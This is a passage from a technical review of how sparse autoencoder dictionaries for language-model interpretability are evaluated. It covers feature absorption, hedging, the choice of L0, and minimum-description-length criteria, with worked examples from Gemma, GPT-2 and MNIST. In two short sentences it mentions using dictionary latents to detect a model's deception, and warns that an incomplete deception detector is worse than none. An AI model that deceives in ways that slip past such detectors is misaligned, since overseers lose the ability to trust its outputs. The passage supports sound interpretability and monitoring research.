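With the shares above, the L1 penalty falls from 0.12 to 0.10. It falls steadily as δ rises, which gives training a continuous path towards absorption, whereas L0 falls only when δ reaches 1 and the general latent stops firing on birds. The proof lets the specific latent's direction get longer, which training normally prevents. With the length held at 1, the absorbing latent has to fire at √2, about 1.41, and the penalty is 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.41, or about 0.108, which is still below the faithful dictionary's 0.12.

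In TopK designs, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error. The same researchers found the same pattern in a BatchTopK dictionary trained on artificial data with one general and one specific feature.

Absorption can occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. In another of their artificial tests, where the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5% of cases, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) suggests that more thorough training wouldn't prevent absorption. In its analysis, a faithful general–specific pair is unstable at the optimum unless the directions line up perfectly. Absorption makes the pair stable because the two latents then never fire together.

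### First letters in real models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, a general concept whose right answer anyone can check. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a new word, whose first letter the model must supply. They then used a probe for each letter, as in the absorption score, to find the matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind.

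In one layer-3 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the letter signal.

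The model relies on that signal. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They then counted such cases among the words that the probe got right. A case counts only if none of the main latents for the letter fire and one other latent that carries part of the letter's direction clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main latents fire weakly or several latents share the letter signal. It also stops at layer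 17 in Gemma-2-2B, because the model moves the letter information away from the word itself at about layer 18.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report an absorption rate of 0.49 on first letters for a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40. BatchTopK was the best design on the frontier at low L0 in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison.

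These figures all concern spelling, which may be an unusually bad case. Every word has a first letter, and common words often get their own latent, which can absorb the first-letter feature. Nobody in these studies measured how often the same thing happens to concepts such as "animal" or "dishonest". Bussmann and colleagues found an example with a more ordinary concept in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent.

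### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that reconstruction error causes a different problem in small ones.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature A and no room for one for feature B. When both are present, a latent with only A's direction leaves all of B out of the reconstruction. If its direction also includes a little of B, the reconstruction is slightly wrong whenever A occurs alone and noticeably better whenever the two occur together. The error is squared, so many small mistakes can cost less than a few large ones. If the latent fires at a constant value whenever A is present, and the dictionary's fixed offset can also hold some of B, the error is lowest when the amount of B in the latent is

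$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If B occurs on 20% of inputs with A and never without it, the best amount of B to include in A's latent is 0.2, which reduces the average error from B on inputs with A from 0.20 to 0.16. If B occurs on 10% of inputs with A and 20% of inputs without it, the best amount is −0.1. If A and B are independent, the best amount is zero.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging, and they found the same three outcomes when they trained single-latent SAEs on artificial data. When B occurred only with A, the latent's similarity to B was about a quarter of its similarity to A, slightly above the formula's 0.2 because the latent also fires more strongly when B is present. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in this case or when A and B were negatively correlated, because mixing in B doesn't make the latent fire more often. It did help when B was more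 likely alongside A but also occurred without it.

They tested for hedging in language models indirectly. They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it for another 250 million, alongside a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new ones. They measured that shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. The difference was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and fell as dictionaries grew, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

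In one dictionary they added a single latent, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Hedging would produce this change, since style sheets are one kind of thing that "rel" can link to. The measurement depends on nothing else moving old latents towards new ones, but the comparison copy and the random directions rule out the most obvious alternatives.

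A larger dictionary therefore has less hedging and more absorption. Changing the size alone can't remove both.

### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present, whereas the frontier plot treats it as a free choice. If L0 is set lower, a dictionary may be unable to activate latents for all the features present, even if it has a latent for each one. Mixing correlated features then reduces reconstruction error, for the same reason as in hedging.

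In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment, five features were each present on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. One feature tended to occur with the other four. A dictionary trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they started another dictionary from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the fifth. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents took on a negative component of it. This could be a common problem in language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might end up with a negative component of Harry Potter.

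A larger experiment tested the frontier directly, with 50 features, 100-entry activations and a correct L0 of 11. Since the researchers knew the features, they could build a dictionary that contained exactly those and compare its error with that of trained dictionaries. At an L0 of 5, the true-feature dictionary had a squared error of 4.88. The trained one had an error of 2.73, even though every one of its latents was a mixture of features. The true features therefore score much worse on the frontier whenever the comparison is made below the correct L0. At an L0 of 11, training recovered the true features exactly. At 18, it produced some mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

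Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the correct L0 the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so a small change towards mixing features always reduces that error. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training doesn't fully undo the damage. A run that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 found the right features, but a run that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

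This is the clearest evidence that selecting by the frontier can pick the wrong dictionary. It comes from artificial data with features at right angles to each other, where a correct L0 exists by construction. For real models, the researchers needed an indirect sign. Latents that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions, so they averaged the similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{mean over pairs } i<j \text{ of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

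On the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, it rose sharply when L0 dropped below about 200. Sparse probing over more than 100 tasks also worked best near 200. Many public dictionaries, even those for large models, have an L0 under 100, so on this evidence most of them are too sparse.

Other evidence points to lower L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommended 50 to 150 and found that lower L0 often helps people interpret latents. In the first-letter tests, the cleanest latents came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The case against very low L0 is strong, but a real model may not have one correct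 value.

### A dictionary with one active latent

Mixing and absorption both reduce the number of active latents by giving a combination of features its own direction. Suppose ten independent features each appear at a fixed strength on 30% of inputs. A dictionary with one latent per feature has an L0 of 3. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 1,023 combinations also reconstructs every input exactly, but its L0 is 0.97, because a single latent fires unless all ten features are absent. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point about the "red triangle" latent.

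Continuing in this way eventually produces the dictionary of unlimited size that Gao and colleagues warned about, which reconstructs each activation with a single latent. Such a dictionary explains nothing, because two activations that share nine of their ten features get unrelated latents, and the code doesn't show what they have in common.

Nobody could train the full version for a real model, because a dictionary would need more than 10^1,000 directions to explain 90% of an arbitrary activation with 2,304 entries using one latent. But even a dictionary of ordinary size can use its latents for combinations, and comparing dictionaries of the same size doesn't prevent that. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary of doubled size represented new concepts, while the rest covered old concepts more sparsely. The next section measures this feature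 splitting in bits.

### Whether reconstruction is to blame

Defenders of reconstruction can point out that in the bird example both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, and sparsity alone favours the wrong one. They can argue that researchers should therefore fix the sparsity term and keep reconstruction as the goal. *C²R* (2026) traces both absorption and splitting to the usual objective measuring sparsity one activation at a time, which doesn't encourage a dictionary to use the same latents for the same feature across tokens. It adds a term that does, and reports much less absorption than leading designs, with no loss of reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues also blame a short-sighted objective, and their Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 while lowering the variance explained from 72% to 70%.

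A milder repair would be to keep the usual penalty and choose its weight λ more carefully. A result from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, shows the limits of that. They consider a general concept such as fruit, with k specific ones (apple, banana, pear) present together, and a penalty of λ for each active latent. One shared "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, where α is the size of what distinguishes each specific concept. Separate latents for the specific concepts cost kλ and leave no error. The shared latent is cheaper when

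$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. Zhang and colleagues call the shared latent's replacement of the specific ones "absorption", although here it is the specific latents that disappear. A faithful dictionary would use the "fruit" latent and all three specific ones. Its sparsity penalty would be (k + 1)λ, and it would reconstruct no more than the specific latents alone, so no positive λ gives it the lowest loss.

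The reply about the penalty also doesn't cover hedging, which comes from reconstruction error and often persists under a stronger penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka dictionaries hedge more because their inner levels are in effect very small dictionaries. Weighting the levels differently improved several downstream scores, but some of both problems remained.

Choosing L0 well is a better answer to the mixing problem. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, training for reconstruction alone at the correct L0 recovered every feature. Some JumpReLU training on that data also settles near the correct L0 on its own, for a wide range of penalty weights. But their similarity measure has a long flat stretch in one of the Gemma tests, and they say it is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. The data also had correlated features but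 no strict general–specific pairs, so the result doesn't show whether a correct L0 prevents absorption. When absorption frees an active latent, a real dictionary can probably always use it for something else.

So the frontier can still be informative if comparisons avoid very low L0. Even at higher L0, a small lead may reflect absorption, and the plot can't show whether it does.

### Whether a flawed latent can still be useful

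A latent that doesn't match one of the model's features may still be useful. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the concept "starts with L" is split between a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues see no harm in that, since both are easy to identify, and some users would prefer the pair. Absorption is also probably fine for some purposes, such as using a "bird" direction that includes "animal" to make a model write about birds. The same researchers suggest that absorption could help people work out which concepts fall under others, because it leaves a recognisable mismatch between a latent's encoder and its direction.

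The defence is weakest when someone depends on a latent to catch every case. If people trusted a latent that appears to detect deception but misses one kind of it, that would be worse than no detector. Editing suffers too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B reported for a word by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another letter. This worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. Even in the dictionaries where it worked best, the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others.

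## The case for description length in place of sparsity

L0 counts every active latent as one, however large the dictionary is and however rarely that latent fires, so giving combinations of features their own directions lowers it. Some researchers instead count the bits needed to describe the activations with a dictionary, and prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest description at a fixed accuracy. A larger dictionary then needs more bits to identify each active latent, because picking one latent out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking one out of a thousand takes about 10.

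### Describing data in as few bits as possible

The proposal rests on the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Suppose a sender wants to get data to a receiver in as few bits as possible. If the data is a million digits that repeat "01", the sender can send that rule and the number of repeats. If the digits mostly follow the rule, the sender can add a list of exceptions. This two-part code describes a model of the data and then whatever the model leaves open. A model that is too simple leaves a long list of exceptions, and an elaborate one takes many bits to send. MDL chooses the model with the shortest total description, which makes it a measurable form of Occam's razor, the rule that the simpler of two equally accurate explanations is better.

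Code lengths come from probabilities. The best code spends log₂(1/P) bits on an outcome with probability P, so a one-in-eight chance costs 3 bits and a near certainty costs almost nothing. The average cost is called the entropy. For a latent that is either on or off, and on for a share p of tokens, the entropy in bits per token is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs about 0.08 bits per token, and one that fires on 10% costs about 0.47.

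Researchers in image processing applied this to sparse dictionaries well before anyone used them on language models. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, split the cost of describing a small patch of an image, y, into three parts:

$$L(y, a, D) = L(e \mid a, D) + L(a \mid D) + L(D)$$

D is the dictionary, a is the list of coefficients, and e is the remaining error. Encoding the error also takes bits, so another active direction is worth using only if it saves more bits on the error than its coefficient needs. Nobody has to choose a penalty weight λ. Their program also sets the dictionary size, by deleting any direction that makes the average description longer. On one test image, it started with 512 directions and kept 200.

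The dictionaries compressed photographs from the usual 8 bits per pixel to 4.08. At removing noise from four images at two noise levels, the method did slightly worse than a carefully tuned alternative in seven of the eight cases and better in one. That is a good result for a method without tuning, but the test didn't measure whether a person could interpret the directions.

A longer version, *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), examines the effect of rounding. Rounding coefficients more coarsely saves bits but increases the error. This tradeoff is fairly easy to handle for digital images because pixel values are whole numbers, so the error never has to be recorded in finer steps than the pixels. Neural network activations have no natural step size, so someone has to decide how precise the description should be.

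Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) brought the idea to neural networks. Its researchers lacked a satisfactory definition of a feature and a way to tell how many latents a dictionary should have. They suggested solving both problems by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", and they measured the total information in the dictionary and its coefficients. They trained dictionaries of many sizes on artificial data, made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The curve "bounced" when the dictionary had as many directions as the data had true factors, and dictionaries of that size also matched the true factors best. The researchers wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find, but they asked readers to treat the note like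 preliminary results from a lab meeting.

### A dictionary as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, made the most developed case for using description length on SAEs. In their version, the sender encodes an activation and sends the latent values, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. The decoder must also be sent, but only once. For a dictionary of 25,000 latents on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, the decoder takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. Spread over 500 million tokens, that is 0.3 bits per token, so they leave it out of the description length.

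They also leave the error out of the description length, whereas Ramírez and Sapiro included it. They set a tolerance ε and compare only dictionaries whose loss stays below it. The loss can be the reconstruction error or the model's prediction loss after the reconstructions are spliced in.

A short code by itself would not be enough, because a compressed file is short and nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity. An explanation e of a set of latent values meets it if explaining the set amounts to explaining each latent and adding the results:

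$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Adding descriptions in words means stringing them together, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" give "the big blue bouncy ball", while adding activations means adding vectors. Without the condition, a reader might have to learn what each pair of latents means in combination, and 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn. An ordinary SAE decoder satisfies the condition because every latent adds its own direction regardless of the others. A nonlinear decoder might allow shorter codes, but the meaning of one latent could then depend on all the rest.

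Independent additivity also fixes how to count. The cost of a code is the sum of the costs of its latents, each taken alone, even if some of them usually fire together. When nothing is known about how often each latent fires, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

B is the number of bits used for each active latent's value and D is the number of latents, so log₂ D bits identify which latent fired. If two dictionaries have the same size and precision, this bound ranks them by L0, as the frontier does. The rankings can differ when the sizes differ, because doubling a dictionary adds one bit for every active latent. At an L0 of 65 and about 21.6 bits per active latent, doubling the dictionary lowers the bound only if L0 falls below about 62.

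The more exact version uses the observed frequencies. Researchers round each latent's values into bins, and if latent i falls into bin α on a share p of tokens, the total cost is

$$\sum_{i,\alpha} -p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha$$

The most common bin is usually zero, which costs very little. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose a dictionary in five steps:

1. Set the tolerance ε, the largest loss they will accept.
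2. Train a set of SAEs, with different sizes and values of L0, that meet it.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance, which gives the precision to use.
4. Calculate the description length of each SAE from the rounded values.
5. Keep the SAE with the shortest description.

This method chooses among dictionaries that are already trained, and they note that training many of them may take a lot of compute. Adding the entropy to the training loss would avoid the need to train so many, but they leave that to future work.

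### An example with GPT-2

To show that a typical SAE does compress, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 with two extremes. One extreme sends the activation itself. The other has a separate latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so exactly one latent fires on each token. With B at 7 bits, the bound gives these costs:

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
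|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible passage | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 2,006 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |

For the middle row, *Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits, which doesn't follow from its formula. After a reader pointed this out in a comment on the forum version, one of the researchers explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits that identify the passage by 7 instead of adding 7 bits to them. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the code with one latent per passage moves from longest to second shortest.

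The correction matters less than the fact that the method leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Suppose the extreme dictionary had one latent for each of the 500 million tokens in a training set, instead of one for every passage that could exist. Naming a latent would take 29 bits, and the bound would be 36 bits per token, far below the SAE's 1,405. Sending the dictionary would take about 6,144 more bits per token at 8 bits per number, which would rule it out if the method counted them. Measuring the tolerance on held-out data, which Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small datasets, would also exclude it, because it would do badly on new text.

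The comparison with raw activations is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the raw activation loses almost nothing. For a fairer comparison, information theory gives a ceiling on the length of an ideal dense code that may also lose 7% of the variance. The ceiling is ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, per entry, which is 1,473 bits for 768 entries and only slightly more than the SAE's 1,405. But 1,405 is too high. If the 25,000 latents fire equally often, the entropy form needs about 652 bits instead of 950 to identify the active ones, and the total falls to about 1,107. The SAE's code is therefore probably shorter than a dense one of equal accuracy, but by much less than in the table. It may not be shorter at all, because real activations can compress well below the ceiling.

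### Feature splitting in bits

The stronger part of the argument concerns feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser dictionary spreads one concept over several narrower latents. The forum version distinguishes useful splitting from wasteful splitting. Splitting is useful when latents for quantifiers and for category theory replace a single latent for mathematical terminology, because they add new distinctions. It is mostly wasteful when dozens of latents all represent the letter P in different contexts, an example from earlier work at Anthropic.

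Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, always at the same strength. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. They reconstruct equally well, and the only difference is the cost:

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
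| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is always lower for the dictionary with three latents. Its description length is lower only if A and B occur together more than about 2.5% of the time. Each occurs 10% of the time, so by chance they would occur together 1% of the time, and at that rate the extra latent makes the description longer.

The same count also penalises the extreme case from the previous section, with ten independent features that each appear on 30% of inputs. A latent for each feature takes 8.8 bits, while a latent for each of the 1,023 combinations takes 10.1, even though it lowers L0 from 3 to 0.97. The simpler bound, with no bits for the values, gives about 10.0 for the ten latents and 9.7 for the combinations, so it slightly favours the combinations. Description length therefore has to use the entropy form to discourage splitting.

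The totals differ, and so one dictionary is preferred, only because independent additivity requires counting each latent separately. Both dictionaries give the receiver the same information, which is which of four cases holds (neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both). An ideal code for the four cases would use 0.938 bits in the upper row and 0.680 in the lower, whichever latents the dictionary had. When A and B are unrelated, two latents already achieve this ideal length. When they are closely linked, counting them separately ignores the link, and a latent for the pair removes most of the resulting excess.

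The description-length rule depends on how often properties occur together, which may not determine whether a latent matches the model's own features. If nearly every triangle in the data were red, the "red triangle" latent would shorten the description, just as it lowers L0.

### Parents and children

Some features always come with a more general one, as "bird" comes with "animal" in the earlier example of feature absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that uses the relationship. The sender first says whether the animal latent is on, and only if it is does the sender say whether the bird latent is on. The cost is

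$$H(p_A) + p_A\, H(p_{B|A})$$

where p with the subscript B|A is the share of animal tokens that are also bird tokens. With animals on 10% of tokens and birds on 2%, as before, this share is 0.2. The possible dictionaries compare as follows:

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Animal except birds" and "bird", coded separately | 0.10 | 0.544 |
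| "Animal", then "bird" if there is an animal | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The parent-and-child code never needs more bits than separate latents for birds and other animals, and it needs strictly fewer if some animals are birds and some are not. Every token falls into one of three cases: no animal, a bird, or another animal. The length of the parent-and-child code equals the entropy of those three cases, which is the minimum for any code. The paper gives the expected L0 of this code as p_A plus the share of animals that are birds, which would be 0.30 here. The correct value is p_A + p_B, or 0.12, because the bird latent fires on 2% of all tokens.

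The table also gives evidence against description length as a cure for absorption. In an ordinary dictionary, where the sender codes latents separately, the absorbing version takes fewer bits than the faithful one, just as it has a lower L0. The faithful version takes fewer bits only under the special code, where it saves 0.002 bits. The saving is larger for common features, and would be about 0.12 bits if the animal feature were active on half of all tokens and the bird feature on a quarter. But an ordinary SAE can't achieve this saving, because the encoder and decoder both need the hierarchy built in. Some designs, such as Matryoshka dictionaries, have some hierarchy, but their training isn't designed to minimize description length.

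Both the splitting example and the animal example also assume latents that are either on or off, but real latents have values that take bits to encode. If each value takes 7 bits, as in the GPT-2 example, then reducing L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 saves 0.07 bits, several times the 0.016 bits that splitting added to the description length. The absorbing dictionary likewise saves 0.14 bits of values on birds, which makes its description clearly shorter than the parent-and-child code. These savings require the strengths of the two features to rise and fall together, because a single latent has one value and can't reconstruct both a strong A with a weak B and a weak A with a strong B. How far description length discourages splitting and absorption in a real model therefore depends on how independently the strengths of related features vary, which these examples leave out.

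### Two codes for one activation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that description length solves three problems: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and what is sometimes called the choosing problem. The choosing problem is that a dictionary may allow several equally good codes for the same activation, each leading to a different explanation.

A dictionary could include the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 4) is then the sum of the first two directions with values 1 and 4, and also the sum of the first and third with values 4 and 5. Both codes have an L0 of 2 and no error, so reconstruction and sparsity scores can't distinguish them. If people have labelled the directions "brackets", "mathematics" and "being unable to do something", the activation is interpreted as brackets and mathematics under the first code,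 and as brackets and inability under the second.

Description length breaks the tie by using fewer bits for more common values. Suppose the first latent takes the value 1 on a fifth of the tokens where it fires and the value 4 on a hundredth of them. The value 1 then takes 2.3 bits to encode and the value 4 takes 6.6. If the other two latents need the same number of bits, the code made of brackets and mathematics is 4.3 bits shorter. Exact ties become rare because description length varies continuously, whereas L0 changes in whole steps.

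The standard criteria do have this gap, but description length isn't the only way to close it. The first code has an L1 sum of 5 and the second has 9, so the penalty in an ordinary ReLU SAE is already lower for the first. Supporters of description length would answer that the L1 penalty is there for convenience in training, and that using it to break ties adds a third criterion to accuracy and sparsity. In practice the encoder also produces only one code for each activation, so the problem becomes whether to trust that code, since another encoder trained for the same decoder might produce a different one.

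### The test on handwritten digits

In the main experiment in favour of MDL, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, rather than on a language model. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 and trained dictionaries with many combinations of size and L0 that met it. They used about 5 bits for each active value, because rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then compared the dictionaries' description lengths and looked at random samples of their latents.

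Small dictionaries with a high L0 had long descriptions because each token of data needed many values. Their latents showed small fragments of digits, or dense patterns like those from principal component analysis. Very large dictionaries with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying each active latent took many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

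This is the kind of bounce that Anthropic had hoped to find in real data, and the result is intuitive, since people build digits out of strokes. L0 alone would have missed it, because at equal error L0 favours the memorised digits. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, knowing what a stroke should look like. They didn't report blind ratings or test whether the stroke latents were better for any task. They also noticed that the description seemed to start getting longer at about the dictionary size where some latents stop firing, but they didn't test this systematically. If it holds up, counting dead latents might lead to much the same choice of size.

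### How much the answer depends on the settings

Choosing L0 by MDL requires a tolerance for error, and the optimal L0 can change with that tolerance. This weakens the argument that MDL replaces an arbitrary choice of L0 with a measured optimum. A reader of the forum version asked whether one SAE might have the lower loss at a small number of bits and another at a large number. One of the researchers expected this if every latent used the same precision, but hadn't tested it rigorously. If the curves do cross, which SAE is better depends on how much error is acceptable, and the frontier has the same problem.

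The precision of the values matters too. Suppose two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error. One has 4,096 latents and an L0 of 60, and the other has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 48. Naming a latent takes 12 bits in the smaller dictionary and 16 in the larger. The bound gives

| Bits per value | 4,096 latents, L0 of 60 | 65,536 latents, L0 of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 840 | 864 |
| 4 | 960 | 960 |
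| 7 | 1,140 | 1,104 |

The smaller dictionary scores better with coarse values and the larger one with fine values. Step 3 of the procedure sets the precision by a rule, so a researcher can't directly choose a precision that favors one dictionary. But the rule depends on the tolerance ε, and a stricter tolerance will usually require finer values. The choice of ε therefore affects the result through both the precision and the list of dictionaries that qualify.

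Ramírez and Sapiro's original method had less of this problem because it counted the bits needed to encode the error. It could do this because pixel values are whole numbers. For activations, the nearest equivalent to whole-number precision would be the precision that the rest of the network needs. A tolerance on the model's prediction loss can set this precision indirectly.

### What later work has measured

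The GPT-2 comparison is calculated from a dictionary's published settings and doesn't test whether dictionaries with shorter descriptions have better latents. Later work has mostly not tested this either. Ayonrinde helped develop SAEBench, but none of its eight evaluations measures description length. In his 2026 audit of the suite, Chanin listed one new metric added since its publication, which was another probing test.

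Several papers use rate–distortion theory, which studies the shortest code (the rate) that keeps the error (the distortion) below a limit, but they don't measure the rate in bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats SAE training as a rate–distortion problem, with the L1 sum of the latent values as the rate. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 instead.

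Their result still gives reason to doubt that efficient codes will be readable. They assume a list of true concepts at right angles to each other and a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts. In one worked case, there are three concepts and two latents, which can both fire. Replacing the latent for concept j with one for i and j combined, a form of hedging, lowers the error whenever j occurs with i more often than without it. A dictionary of pure latents then has either more error or more active latents. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the data, more than the design or the training method, determines how much the latents mix concepts. Counting bits would change exactly when mixing helps, but the calculations above suggest that it wouldn't remove the effect, because a frequent pair also gets its own latent under MDL.

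They went on to test SAEBench's scores on TopK and ReLU dictionaries for Gemma. They reason that if purer latents require a higher L0 or a higher error, a dictionary that is lower on both than another should have more mixed latents. They counted how often each score contradicted this prediction across pairs of dictionaries. For TopK, automated interpretability did so in 89% of pairs and sparse probing in 35%, where a random score would do so in half. They take this as evidence that automated interpretability doesn't measure how mixed latents are. A supporter of the frontier could cite the same result, because in 89% of pairs the dictionary with better sparsity and reconstruction also got the better interpretability score. The theorem concerns the purest dictionary possible at each level of L0 and error. Trained dictionaries may be far from that limit, so the one with lower L0 and error needn't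 be the more mixed of a pair.

Description length in actual bits has been more useful for comparing designs whose latents aren't alike. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studies dictionaries whose latents activate together in fixed blocks, so a concept can have several dimensions. It argues that comparing these with SAEs at the same reconstruction error is unfair, because an SAE can activate any combination of latents. Counting bits puts the two on the same scale. In a dictionary of 16,384 directions, naming four separate latents takes 56 bits, whereas naming one block of four takes 12, and the four values take the same number of bits either way. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description, and the best size fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. This suggests that some visual concepts need more than one direction, which L0 couldn't have shown. The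 evidence is limited to image models and to compression.

### Short codes and readable ones

The principle does not ensure that a short code is readable. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a learned program that compresses activations sent between two parts of a language model. At an early point in GPT-2 small, the program needed about 150 bits per token to match the uncompressed model's perplexity, which is another way of expressing prediction loss. That is about a tenth of the SAE's 1,405 bits, and far below the 12,288 bits of the uncompressed activations. The program's designers had no reason to make the code intelligible.

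Ayonrinde and colleagues would exclude such a program, since it needn't satisfy independent additivity. That is a fair answer, but much of the argument then rests on the condition instead of description length. Every ordinary SAE meets the condition through its decoder, even one whose latents are memorised digits. Description length still has to separate good dictionaries from bad ones among these SAEs, and the evidence that it can is the comparison on MNIST and the toy examples.

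Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length to a count of latents, which treats a very complicated entity and a very simple one as equal. But they say it is still an open question how to ensure that SAE explanations pick out features that affect the model's later behaviour. Some latents in a dictionary trained for reconstruction may have little effect on the model's output. Setting the tolerance on the prediction loss instead of the reconstruction error should help, because a latent the model ignores would add bits without lowering the loss. The procedure allows this, but the MNIST study used reconstruction error.

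## The case for judging dictionaries by the tasks they are used for

Description length and the sparsity–fidelity frontier are both measures of how well a dictionary encodes activations. Some researchers instead ask whether someone with the dictionary can do a job better than someone without it. The job, such as spotting harmful requests to a chatbot, should matter to people with no interest in dictionaries, and the comparison should include the simplest methods that could do the same job.

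Judging dictionaries by the tasks they are used for doesn't require a list of a model's true features, which nobody has. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued for this approach in a March 2025 report from Google DeepMind. They think current dictionaries are far from capturing a set of true concepts, and they are unsure that such a set exists. An approximate understanding of a model might still be enough to detect deception. But if dictionaries will eventually help with tasks that hard, they should already let researchers do something that is difficult without them.

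The test needs simple alternatives, usually called baselines. A latent that identifies French text with 95% accuracy is less impressive if a classifier trained directly on the activations reaches 99%. Comparing dictionaries only with each other can't reveal this, because they could all be worse than using no dictionary.

### Probes in difficult conditions

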